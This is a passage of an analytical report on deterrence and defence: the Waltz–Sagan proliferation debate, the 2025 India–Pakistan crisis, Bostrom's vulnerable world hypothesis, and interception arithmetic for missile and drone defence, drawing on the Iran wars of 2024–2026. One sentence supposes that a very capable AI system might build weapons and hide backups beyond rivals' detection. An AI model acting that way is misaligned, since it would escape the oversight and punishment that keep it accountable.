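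He also did not think a deterrent had to be large. He suggested that a small state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let others believe it had more. An attacker would have to find and destroy all of them. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee 100 percent. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten weapons independently, the chance of destroying all ten is only 35 percent. If the chance per weapon rises to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all ten is about 90 percent, which still leaves roughly a one in ten chance of losing a city.

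Waltz thought a world with two great powers was more peaceful than one with more, because each knew whom to fear and neither had to guess how strong a rival coalition was. He was optimistic about nuclear proliferation because he expected small arsenals to spread slowly while the two superpowers stayed far ahead. China's growing arsenal now weakens that assumption. Sood puts it at about 500 warheads and reports expectations that it will triple over the next decade.

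Scott Sagan became Waltz's main opponent, and in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the two disagree about whether new nuclear states would have adequate control over their weapons. Sagan's pessimism applies even when rulers are sane. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Arms Control* explains that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control nuclear weapons, so deterrence theory has to be combined with a theory of how organisations behave. For example, a government may want its missiles hidden, while the unit in charge parks them in the same shelter every night out of routine. An officer corps may also favour attacking a rival before the rival finishes building its own bomb.

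In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, and India later dismissed three officers for not following procedure. Sagan's theory predicts such accidents. But Pakistan did not retaliate, which fits Waltz's view that nuclear-armed states act carefully.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is a good reason to weigh Sagan's warning heavily in policy, but it does not show how likely a disaster is. Deterrence theory does not settle the matter either. Zagare observes that classical theorists have used the same assumptions both to support and to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, which he attributes to the assumptions' logical inconsistency.

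### Can a formal model settle it?

A model by the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito implied that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament races lead to war, because larger arsenals leave more weapons to retaliate with after a first strike. *Arms Races and War Initiation* criticised the model for relying on questionable assumptions about when a nuclear attack could be deterred.

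The economists Brito and Intriligator also studied the spread of nuclear weapons in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981). In *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996), they warned against trusting formal work on the subject, including research in their own field. They argued that the effect of adding nuclear states depends on how much each state's probability of starting a war changes, not only on whether it rises or falls.

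Hypothetical numbers illustrate their point. If nine states each have a 0.1 percent yearly chance of starting a nuclear war, the total risk is about 0.9 percent. Suppose a tenth state gets the bomb, and every state responds by being more careful. If the chance per state falls to 0.08 percent, the total falls to 0.8 percent. If it falls only to 0.095 percent, the total rises to 0.95 percent. Greater caution therefore lowers the total risk only if it is enough to offset the risk from the added state, and nobody can measure such chances precisely enough to tell whether it is.

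Brito and Intriligator thought accidents and other unintended events probably mattered more than deliberate attack. Their view supports Sagan, because Waltz's argument depends mainly on deliberate choices.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan are a hard case for Waltz's argument because they are hostile neighbours with small arsenals and a territorial dispute. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan asked whether those tests would stabilise the region or lead to nuclear war. So far they have done neither, and Sood counts six conflicts and crises since then, in 1999, 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025.

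The latest crisis between India and Pakistan began on 22 April 2025, when terrorists killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India held Pakistan responsible and struck nine sites on 7 May. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, and Pakistan used conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles against India for the first time. Both sides also sent attack drones. India hit targets deeper in Pakistani Punjab than it had since the 1971 war, and Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died by the time of the ceasefire on 10 May.

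Nuclear weapons seem to have limited the fighting between India and Pakistan. India avoided military targets in its opening strikes, both governments tried to control escalation, and the Stimson Center found less overt nuclear signalling than in many of the two countries' earlier crises. This broadly fits Waltz's prediction that nuclear-armed states would fight only for small gains.

Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, write that Pakistan's nuclear weapons have so far deterred major Indian retaliation for terrorist attacks. That protection looks weaker after 2025. India's responses have grown in intensity and scope since 2016, and the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* notes that the limits on the fighting were no longer geographic. The two countries also disagree about what nuclear weapons are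 for. India has a policy of not using them first, while Pakistan keeps its threshold for using them low and ambiguous to offset India's stronger conventional forces. Each side sometimes saw escalation in responses that the other may have meant as proportionate.

The United States played a major part in ending the crisis between India and Pakistan, especially in the final hours, and Sood thinks the two countries may need an outsider's help to find a face-saving way out. This complicates the idea that deterrence works best with only two parties, since a third power can carry messages and give both rivals an excuse to stop.

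Survival alone is weak evidence of safety, as with the four decades of the Cold War. If each of the six crises had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, the probability of avoiding nuclear war in all of them would still have been 53 percent.

The crisis also shows how a small group can set two nuclear powers against each other. India could not easily punish the gunmen, who were still at large when the Stimson Center published its account later that month. India instead struck places linked to militant groups. Pakistan had had two weeks' warning, so few militants were probably there. Pakistan reported 40 civilian deaths. The strikes punished a state and people who lived there for an attack that others had carried out.

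### Attackers whom punishment does not reach

In the inequality given earlier, an attacker that hides lowers r, the chance that retaliation reaches the right party. An attacker that has no territory or is ready to die lowers C, the harm retaliation would do to it.

A state can still be deterred from an attack that it could carry out anonymously. Waltz doubted that any government would risk setting off a nuclear weapon anonymously, even if retaliation seemed unlikely. Anonymity weakens deterrence more when the expected punishment is modest, as it would be for a cyberattack that shuts down a port.

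Groups without territory differ in how much they have to lose. Some have a sponsor whom the victim can threaten, as India threatened Pakistan, but the threat works only if the sponsor can control the group. Others have bank accounts, leaders who want to live, or supporters whose goodwill they need. A cell of three people who met online may have none of these.

Denial can still discourage people who are willing to die. Such people may also depend on helpers who are not, such as a chemist, a smuggler or a relative who owns a warehouse. Those helpers can be frightened or bribed, and some will go to the police. If each of 20 participants has a 5 percent chance of giving the plot away, it stays secret only 36 percent of the time. With two participants, that rises to 90 percent. Replacing a helper with AI therefore removes someone whom the threat of punishment could have deterred, as well as saving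 the plotters money.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

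Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, states cannot reliably solve serious problems of cooperation with each other, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

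Bostrom illustrates the danger with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". Before doing the research, physicists did not know that a nuclear bomb would need material that is so hard to produce. Suppose passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass had released the same energy. Anyone could then have destroyed a city from a garage. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to, that would be about 800 people today. The threat of retaliation would not deter those who wanted to die, and no government could keep glass, metal and batteries away from everyone.

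One objection is that the thought experiment shows only that such a technology is conceivable. No known weapon is both that easy to make and that destructive, and one may be physically impossible. Bostrom does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he argues that we have no policy for undoing such an invention, so it is partly luck that we have not made one so far.

Another objection is that few people want to commit mass murder. There is good evidence for this, since people can already kill many others with trucks, fires or poison, and very few do. People who combine that desire with skill and patience are rarer still. But their small number is less reassuring if each of them could destroy a city.

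The example also assumes that there is no defence, so it cannot show that none would exist. Future inventions may also include vaccines, sensors and shelters. For this report's question, the order in which weapons and defences arrive matters more than which ones are eventually invented, because a defence that arrives ten years after the weapon could be too late.

Many readers object most strongly to the remedy. Leaving the semi-anarchic condition would require very intrusive policing and effective global governance, and whoever controlled them could impose a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, which is a reason to look for other remedies but does not make his hypothesis less likely to be true.

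### The risk from a thousand actors

Suppose, for illustration, that each armed actor has a 0.1 percent chance of attacking in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attack in a year then rises with the number of actors. For n actors it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 0.9 percent for 9 actors and 63 percent for 1,000.

A defence that stops 90 percent of attacks would cut the chance that at least one succeeds among 1,000 actors from 63 to about 9.5 percent a year. That is still ten times the risk from nine undefended actors, and it builds up to 63 percent over a decade. To bring the risk down to 0.9 percent a year, the defence would have to stop about 99.1 percent of attacks, or about 99.9 percent with 10,000 actors.

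The least plausible assumption is that each actor's chance of attacking is independent of the others'. A leaked recipe would help many attackers at once, and a successful attack might inspire imitators. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* uses 14 interrelated scenarios, involving factors such as false alarms, crises and conventional wars. These scenarios are hard to reduce to a separate probability for each state.

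When attacks cluster, fewer years have any, but the worst years have many more. Suppose there are still 1,000 actors, each with an average yearly chance of attacking of 0.1 percent, but the chance is 0.01 percent in nine years out of ten and 0.91 percent in the tenth. The average yearly chance of at least one attack falls from 63 to about 19 percent. Planning for the average would still be a mistake, because the bad year would have about nine attacks, and a defence that could handle one or two might collapse under nine.

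The rate probably isn't constant either. The nine nuclear states are governments with a lot to lose, so the next thousand actors might have a much higher chance of attacking than 0.1 percent. Their chance could also be lower if most of them acquire the capability by accident, as the owner of a powerful AI model might, and never think of using it.

A defence also changes how often people attack. If a 90 percent failure rate deters half of would-be attackers, the yearly risk falls from 9.5 to about 4.9 percent. But a determined attacker may try again. With twelve attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is 72 percent.

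### The attacker's dilemma

People usually think attackers have the advantage because attackers can keep trying. After the Irish Republican Army failed to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in Brighton in 1984, it told her that "we have only to be lucky once". The defender has to stop every attempt, a problem security specialists call the defender's dilemma.

The optimistic reply is that attackers can face a dilemma too, because every attempt risks capture. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q or gets the attacker caught with probability d, and the attacker tries again if neither happens. The chance of succeeding before being caught is q/(q + d). If q is 10 percent and there is no risk of capture, the attacker eventually succeeds. If d is also 10 percent, the attacker succeeds half the time. If d is 40 percent, the chance drops to one in five, even though each attempt still has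 a 10 percent chance of success.

Larger attacks can also be easier to detect. In 2009, the security expert Richard Bejtlich called this the "intruder's dilemma" in computer networks. An intruder has to hide every trace because the defender needs to notice only one. If each compromised computer has a 1 percent chance of exposing the intrusion, 10 computers will expose it about 10 percent of the time and 100 computers about 63 percent of the time. A plot to build 500 drones is similarly harder to hide than a plot to build five, since it involves more purchases, storage and people.

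Detection can deter cheating even when it is uncertain. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied what they call covert adversaries, who are willing to cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. A protocol can deter them by catching cheating with some fixed probability. As in George's formula for deterrence, that probability can be low if the loss from being caught is much larger than the gain from cheating.

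Even without a single world enforcer, victims can retaliate, neighbours can close borders, banks can freeze accounts, and companies can refuse to sell parts. If potential attackers know that most actors will respond this way, attacking can be a bad bet even when many actors are armed. Something similar already happens in trade and social life, where people who cheat lose partners as well as risking legal punishment.

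The argument for mutual deterrence assumes that societies can survive attacks and punish attackers. A society can learn from a failed bombing or a stolen database and catch the culprit next time, but detection that improves with the number of attacks comes too late if the first one destroys the society. Detection that works better on larger attacks is also little help against a weapon that starts small and grows by itself, such as a contagious disease. A very capable AI system, or someone in control of one, might also build weapons and keep backups where no rival could find them, which would weaken both detection and punishment.

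Detecting an attacker in advance can stop even someone willing to die, as when police find a bomb in a garage. Identifying the attacker afterwards deters only people who have something to lose. The attacker's dilemma therefore works against the people in Bostrom's thought experiment only if they are detected before they attack, and a 90 percent detection rate would still leave 80 of his 800 would-be attackers free to try.

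## Can a defence keep up as attacks grow larger and cheaper?

Against an attacker with nothing to lose, the defender has to make the attack itself fail. With missiles and drones, this usually means interception, either by destroying the weapon in flight or by jamming its guidance to divert it. A defence that copes easily with ten weapons can fail badly against two hundred because of the arithmetic of interception. The figures below are illustrative unless sourced.

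### Shots and layers

If one interceptor destroys its target with probability h, a weapon survives n independent shots with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The chance of stopping it is therefore

**1 − (1 − h)ⁿ**

If each shot has an 80 percent chance of hitting (h), two shots give a 96 percent chance of at least one hit. The second shot matters only in the one case in five where the first misses.

An interception rate of 96 percent would be excellent against weapons that carry ordinary explosives. Against nuclear or biological warheads, the defender cares more about the chance that nothing gets through. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) uses this stricter goal. If the defence stops each weapon independently with probability K, the chance of stopping all W of them is K^W. For 20 missiles at 96 percent, that chance is about 44 percent, even though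 less than one missile gets through on average.

| Shots per missile (h = 80%) | Chance of stopping one missile | Chance that none of 20 gets through | Chance that none of 100 gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 80% | 1% | almost zero |
| **2** | 96% | 44% | 2% |
| **3** | 99.2% | 85% | 45% |
| **4** | 99.84% | 97% | 85% |

The table makes a near-perfect defence look affordable. Keeping an 85 percent chance of stopping every missile when the attack grows from 20 missiles to 100 takes only one more shot per missile, though the total number of interceptors rises from 60 to 400. But h may be much lower than designers expect. Wilkening reports that designers in the 1990s hoped for 80 to 85 percent, whereas the American Patriot had apparently managed 9 to 25 percent, or even less, in the 1991 Gulf War. Poorly designed Iraqi missiles had shed fragments and swerved in flight, which made them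 harder to hit. If h is 25 percent, a defender needs twelve shots per missile to match two shots at 80 percent.

The formula also assumes that the shots are independent, but often they are not, because every shot at a missile depends on the defence having found it. Wilkening therefore multiplies the formula by the chance that the defence detects, tracks and correctly identifies the missile. If that chance is 95 percent, no number of interceptors can stop more than 95 percent of missiles. In his example of an attack with ten warheads, the defence cannot have an 80 percent chance of stopping them all if that chance is below 97.8 percent for each warhead, however many interceptors it fires.

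Layered defences have the same weakness. If two independent layers each stop 90 percent of missiles, only 1 percent get through both. But suppose both layers rely on one radar, which has a 5 percent chance of being out of action. Out of 100 missiles, one gets through on average if the radar works, and all 100 get through if it doesn't. The overall average is about six, and five of those come from the case in which the radar fails.

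An attacker can make that case much more likely by striking the radar. Iran has struck radars belonging to THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude. In the Breaking Defense interview *Iran’s targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a ‘big freaking deal’*, the missile defence analyst Tom Karako counts these strikes among the most significant of the conflict. Wilkening had warned that there are few ways to test, under realistic wartime conditions, whether layers fail independently.

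### Running out of shots

Suppose a defender has 200 interceptors and fires two at each incoming missile. It can engage 100 missiles, and about four of them get through. Every missile beyond the hundredth also gets through, so if 150 arrive, the total rises to about 54. According to Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), the claimed effectiveness of the American homeland system at the time depended on firing four interceptors at each missile, which it could do for only about seven missiles at once.

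Firing two interceptors at each missile is a poor choice once the defender knows that 150 missiles are coming. It does better to fire one at every missile and use the 50 left over as second shots. Better still, it can wait to see which missiles survive the first shots and fire the remaining 50 at those, a method known as shoot-look-shoot.

| How the defender uses 200 interceptors against 150 missiles | Missiles that get through, on average |
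|---|---|
| **Two at each missile until none are left** | 54 |
| **One at every missile, with second shots at 50 of them** | 22 |
| **One at every missile, then 50 more at the 30 or so survivors** | 3 |

The interceptors are equally accurate in all three rows. But shoot-look-shoot needs sensors that can tell a hit from a miss, and waiting for the result of the first shot leaves the second interceptor less time to fly, so each site protects a smaller area. Wilkening estimated that the method would take four to nine sites to cover the continental United States, where one might otherwise be enough. A radar can also track and guide only a limited number of interceptors at once, and he treated four shots per target as a reasonable upper limit.

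Attackers can concentrate on one place, and interceptors at other sites may be too far away to help. In Wilkening's example, four sites protect Japan against 100 North Korean missiles, with four interceptors for each missile. If every interceptor could reach every missile, Japan would need 400. Wilkening assumed that North Korea had enough launchers to fire ten missiles a day, so each site needs 40 interceptors ready. If North Korea concentrates on the area one site protects, the 120 interceptors at the other three can't help that day, which raises the total to 520. If North Korea could fire all 100 missiles at once, each site would need 400 interceptors, or 1,600 altogether. The number of launchers can therefore matter as much as the number of missiles.

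Decoys use up interceptors too. According to *The bang–soak theory of missile attack and terminal defense* (2005), an attacker who can see how a defender has divided its interceptors among targets can "soak up" them with its least effective weapons. Suppose the attack of 150 consists of 50 real missiles and 100 decoys that look just like them. A defender who fires two interceptors at each object until it runs out lets about 18 real missiles through, compared with two without the decoys.

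Good sorting removes most of that advantage. If the defender recognises 90 percent of the decoys and mistakes 2 percent of the missiles for decoys, it has to shoot at only 59 objects and has enough interceptors for three shots at each. On average 1.4 missiles get through, one of them because the defender mistook it for a decoy. Wilkening explains that a more cautious filter lets fewer real warheads pass unchallenged but wastes more interceptors on decoys.

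### What the cost-exchange ratio leaves out

Firing two $1 million interceptors at a $100,000 drone gives a cost-exchange ratio of 20 to 1. *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre JAPCC, puts the ratio for Western ships defending themselves and others against the Houthis between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1 per engagement. Interceptors tend to cost more because they have to hit something small and fast, which is harder than hitting a fixed target such as a building. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* found that American defensive missiles cost roughly twice as much as offensive ones.

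The ratio leaves out the damage the drone would have done. With h at 80 percent, the first $1 million interceptor is worth firing if the drone would do more than $1.25 million of damage. A second adds only 16 percentage points to the chance of success, so it is worth firing if the damage would exceed $6.25 million, and a third if it would exceed about $31 million. An American destroyer costs about $2 billion, so its captain should not economise on interceptors. CSIS describes how the USS *Gravely* once used its cheap last-ditch gun against an anti-ship missile, which got within a mile of the ship before the gun destroyed it.

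But some defences are unaffordable even when what they protect is very valuable. Karako thinks people focus far too much on the price of each round, but he also rejects the idea that the United States could spend a trillion dollars a year on missile defence because the country is worth many trillions. A defender can also have nothing left to fire the next day, even if each shot was well worth its price.

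The cost ratio for a single engagement can understate how much the defender must spend. Suppose an attacker has 20 drones at $100,000 each, and the defender has 50 sites that are too far apart to help one another. To have two interceptors per drone at every site, the defender needs 40 at each, or 2,000 in total. At $1 million each, these cost $2 billion, while the drones cost $2 million. The defender has spent a thousand times as much as the attacker, although the ratio for a single engagement is still 20 to 1. Cheap interceptors may also need expensive support. In *Winning the 10,000th shot*, bowoftheseus points out that the APKWS II, an inexpensive guided rocket, needs a crewed aircraft already on patrol to fire it, which adds fuel, maintenance and risk.

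Whether a bad ratio is tolerable depends on how much each side can spend. If defence costs 20 times as much as attack, an armed group that spends $50 million a year on drones forces the defender to spend $1 billion, which a rich state can do for a long time. A rival state that spends $5 billion would force the same defender to spend $100 billion.

A defender can run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. One with 1,000 interceptors that builds 50 a month and fires 300 a month runs out in four months. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* found that the Pentagon had bought an average of nearly 270 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year over a decade. CSIS's *Europe Needs an ASAP Program for Air Defense* cites an estimate that Arab states may have used 800 Patriot and THAAD interceptors within days in early 2026, equal to about three years of those purchases.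 Extra money cannot fix such a shortage quickly. *The American Military's Center of Gravity Report*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO, summarises research which concluded that the industrial base limits how fast the most advanced interceptors can be produced.

The defender can also attack the launchers. Destroying a launcher that would have fired ten more drones saves $20 million in interceptors at the prices above. CSIS argues that the United States cannot "play catch" with the Houthis forever, and that air defences give it time to end the threat by other means. But the defender has to find the launchers first, which may not be possible when they belong to a small clandestine group. If they belong to a nuclear rival, the ability to destroy them looks like preparation for a first strike.

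Finally, a ratio includes only the weapons that an enemy fires. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* argues that much of the value of air defence comes from keeping bombers away and forcing the enemy to use costlier weapons from farther away. This is plausible when the enemy is a state with bombers, but it does not apply to a group that never had any.

### Nitze's three criteria

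Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, proposed criteria in 1985 for judging the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's research programme on ballistic missile defence. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) recounts that a defence had to be effective, able to survive an attack on itself, and "cost-effective at the margin". Nitze explained in 1986 that, to meet the last requirement, maintaining the defence had to cost less than the countermeasures and extra missiles needed to overcome it. This requirement is broader than the cost-exchange ratio, because a rival might use decoys or attack radars instead of buying more missiles.

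*Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a secret White House directive of May 1985, linked two of the criteria to the two kinds of stability described earlier. A rival has a reason to strike an easily destroyed defence first in a crisis, and a reason to add missiles if adding them is cheaper than stopping them. The directive called the cost criterion "much more than an economic argument" because it was meant to discourage the rival from adding missiles. This criterion amounts to Jervis's question about offsetting each dollar the rival spends.

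Costlow argues that a defence that meets the other two criteria should not be rejected just because it fails the one on cost. A rival may not know the true costs, may have better uses for its money, or may not have the money. He notes that the United States paid about $13 billion for an aircraft carrier that a far cheaper weapon could sink, yet nobody concludes that carriers are worthless. He also imagines a system that can stop 200 missiles but costs more than the missiles do. To beat it, an enemy would have to launch more than 200, and the United States might take that for an all-out first strike and respond accordingly.

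He is right that a defence can be worth having even if it fails the cost test, especially against a poor opponent. But his example of 200 missiles depends on the threat of retaliation, which would discourage a government but not someone who expects to die or to stay anonymous. The carrier comparison also misses Nitze's point. The cost criterion is about whether a rival will respond by building more weapons, and a defence can be excellent value for its owner and still give the rival good reason to build more.

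### When both sides invest more

Cheaper weapons let both sides buy more, which could favour attack or defence even if their spending stays in proportion. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that growth often favours attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They reason that small forces leave gaps an attacker can find, while a large enough defence covers everything.

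The simplest model is a ground invasion. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the border, while the attacker concentrates its own. In one version, the border has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 at each point. The attacker puts one unit at each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through in total.

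| Units on each side | Attacking units that break through |
|---|---|
| **1** | 0.8 |
| **2** | 1.2 |
| **3** | 1.2 |
| **4** | 0.8 |
| **5 or more** | 0 |

With five units on each side, the defender has 0.5 at every point, and since no more than one unit fits at a point, the attacker can't gain the superiority it needs. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss history that suggests a similar effect. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. In Normandy in 1944, the Allies used deception to make Germany spread its forces over many possible landing sites. With far larger forces on both sides, Germany might have held all of them.

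They find the same pattern in the search for zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 of them at random, the attacker ends up, on average, with nine that the defender has missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine again, and if each finds all 100, it has none. This assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If developers introduce flaws faster than the defender can find them, the defender never finds them all.

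Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce the pattern:

- full defensive coverage of any one point makes an attack there fail;
- with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point;
- at lower levels of investment, some points are weak enough to exploit;
- the whole attack succeeds to a meaningful degree if it succeeds at any point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

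Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and they would interfere with one another long before there were enough to block every path to the target. If a defender fires two interceptors at every missile, and each has an 80 percent chance of stopping it, 4 percent of missiles get through, which is four out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000. Hits grow tenfold when both sides grow tenfold, so the defender never reaches a point where further investment by both sides helps it.

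Using drones to defend against other drones might be different, because the defending drones can hover around a target, coordinate closely, and attack several intruders one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible but far from certain that such a defence could eventually cover all the approaches to the target.

Later simulations also suggest that swarm defence has thresholds. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulated 2,066 attacking drones against 200 defenders, then varied the number of defenders. The target's chance of destruction dropped sharply around a critical number of defenders, which depended on the assumptions about weapons and losses. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) also found a threshold in weapon range. When the defenders' range was too short, the attacking swarm was effectively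 10 to 100 times larger. Both results come from models of particular engagements, so the numbers should not be applied to a real city, but they suggest that half of a complete swarm defence may provide much less than half the protection.

### What AI changes

AI can improve most of the terms in these calculations for both attackers and defenders. Corsi and colleagues expect it to favour attack in some fields and defence in others. But they think attackers often have a natural advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

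The benefit of better aiming compounds over several shots. Raising h from 80 to 90 percent cuts leakage by half after one shot, from 20 to 10 percent, and by three-quarters after two, from 4 to 1 percent. Gains that large may be hard to get where the defence is already good. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) compared two ways of assigning and steering defending drones in simulation. One treated the attackers as opponents who would respond intelligently, and the other optimised only the defenders' own movements. Against evasive attackers, the first method succeeded 96.8 percent of the time and the second 94.6 percent, so the first had about 41 percent fewer failures.

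Allocating shots is a hard computing problem. With 20 weapons and 20 targets there are about 10²⁶ possible assignments, and smu160 calculates in *Missile Defense is NP-Complete* that checking them all at a billion per second would take more than three billion years. But defenders don't need the perfect answer, and good approximations are much faster. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) tested one on data from 80 cities, although it assigned the targets' values at random. In the earlier example, better allocation alone cut the number of missiles getting through from 54 to 22. Going from 22 to three also required time and good sensors.

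Defenders may need the most help with sensing. Karako says the hard part of stopping drones is detecting and classifying them in the short time after they appear over the horizon, not killing them. Image recognition could improve both, and so ease the limit that tracking places on the whole defence.

Attackers can use similar software to design decoys that resemble real weapons on radar, or to plan routes around defended areas. If two layers of defence each stop 90 percent of weapons, a route that avoids one layer raises the share getting through from 1 to 10 percent. Software can also time launches from many places so that the weapons arrive together. In the example with 150 missiles, that could deny the defender a second round and raise the number getting through from three to 22. Each of these improvements costs the attacker little once the software exists.

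Cheap guidance also helps defenders as well as attackers. Norsk Luftvern's *The Cost Curve Is the Binding Constraint* (2026) puts the price of a Ukrainian interceptor drone at about $2,500, far below the estimated price of the Shaheds it is used against. According to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, the Pentagon wants interceptors for ballistic and hypersonic threats at under $750,000 each, and also plans to buy some 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles by 2030. If AI and automation eventually let both sides double their output, the missile formula implies twice as many hits. Equal progress in production would therefore help the attacker unless defenders can reach full coverage.

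### When defence wins at the margin

Suppose an attacker adds one more object that the defence has to shoot at, at a cost of a. The defender fires n interceptors at each object, they cost c each, and it has m sites that cannot help one another. Keeping the same interception rate everywhere is cheaper than adding the object when

**m × n × c < a**

A defender that fires two $2,500 interceptors at each target needs $5,000 worth at every site for each drone the attacker adds. If a Shahed costs $70,000, as Ukrainian intelligence estimates, the defender spends less than the attacker as long as it supplies fewer than 14 separate sites. With $1 million interceptors, it spends more even at a single site. If the attacker can instead send $7,000 decoys that the defender cannot distinguish from Shaheds, a defender using the $2,500 interceptors spends less than the attacker at one site but more at two.

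The inequality leaves out radars, crews, and interceptors that miss more often than expected. It also holds only the interception rate constant, so a larger attack still does more damage unless the defender adds shots. Defence is most likely to win at the margin when cheap interceptors can move between sites or cover a wide area, sensors can recognise decoys and survive attack, and factories can replace interceptors as fast as the defender uses them. A country with hundreds of exposed power stations starts at a disadvantage. It can reduce this by putting walls and nets around the stations, keeping spare transformers, and spreading generation over more sites so that each hit matters less.

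## What have recent wars shown about air and missile defence?

Iran's attacks on Israel and the Gulf states, and Russia's attacks on Ukraine, have tested these calculations on a large scale. Well-supplied defences have usually stopped at least 80% of incoming weapons. But the attackers have rarely stopped firing as a result, and the defenders have used up interceptors much faster than factories can replace them.

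Most of the figures come from governments at war, which have reasons to overstate their success, and few governments publish enough for outsiders to check. Governments also count differently, so a missile that the defender ignores because it is heading for empty desert may count as a success, as a failure or not at all.

### Iran's attacks in 2024 and June 2025

Iran first attacked Israel directly in April 2024, with more than 300 drones and missiles. Israel said that it and its partners stopped 99 percent of them. The drones took hours to arrive, and Jordan shot down some that crossed its territory. In October 2024 Iran fired only ballistic missiles, about 180 by Israel's count. Such missiles reach Israel in twelve to fifteen minutes. Satellite images later showed about 30 impacts at one air base.

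Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles back over twelve days. Israel put its interception rate at about 86 percent. American forces reportedly fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors to help, more than a year's production, but Israel still ran short. Hindustan Times' *Gulf States in Race Against Time to Repel Iran's Counterattack* reports that Israel rationed interceptors in the last days of the war and accepted hits on some civilian areas to protect strategic sites. Iran also fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. One hit a communications facility, according to Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war* (2026).

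### The opening weeks of the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired back at more than a dozen countries. The fullest early account is *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), written for JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel. Cicurel counts over 430 ballistic missiles on the first day and an average of fewer than 30 a day in the second week. In a little over three weeks, Iran launched about 1,560 ballistic missiles, 3,770 drones and 28 cruise missiles.

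The United Arab Emirates said that in the first three days Iran fired 174 ballistic missiles, 8 cruise missiles and 689 drones at it, and that 44 of the drones and none of the missiles hit the country. By that count, it stopped about 94 percent of the drones. After 9 March the UAE reported only how many weapons it had detected, so its reports don't show its later interception rate.

Park found in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that Gulf states were reporting interception rates of 80 to 90 percent. The United States had not independently verified these figures, and they may include weapons that American forces shot down, but they match the best rates Ukraine has achieved when it had enough interceptors. Cicurel puts the rate for the whole region at over 90 percent.

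Cicurel's totals give a hit rate per launch of about 5 percent for Iran's drones and 6 percent for its ballistic missiles, so they do not support his argument that drones were harder to stop. He bases that argument on the number of hits, more than 180 by drones and just over 90 by ballistic missiles, but Iran launched far more drones. In the UAE's count, however, only drones got through. The two counts may differ partly because Israel, which took many of the missile hits, faced a type of warhead described below.

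### Why the number of launches fell

American and Israeli aircraft hunted Iran's missile launchers from the first day. According to Cicurel, Israeli officials said Iran had about 300 launchers on 3 March and 160 on 11 March. Park cites an Israeli claim that 70 percent were out of action by day 16. Breaking Defense gives a more cautious estimate that roughly half may have survived.

This greatly reduced the load on the defences. At two interceptors per missile, stopping 430 missiles takes 860 interceptors, while stopping 30 takes 60. No existing stockpile could have supported many days like the first. Lockheed Martin, which makes the newest Patriot interceptors, built 620 of them in all of 2025.

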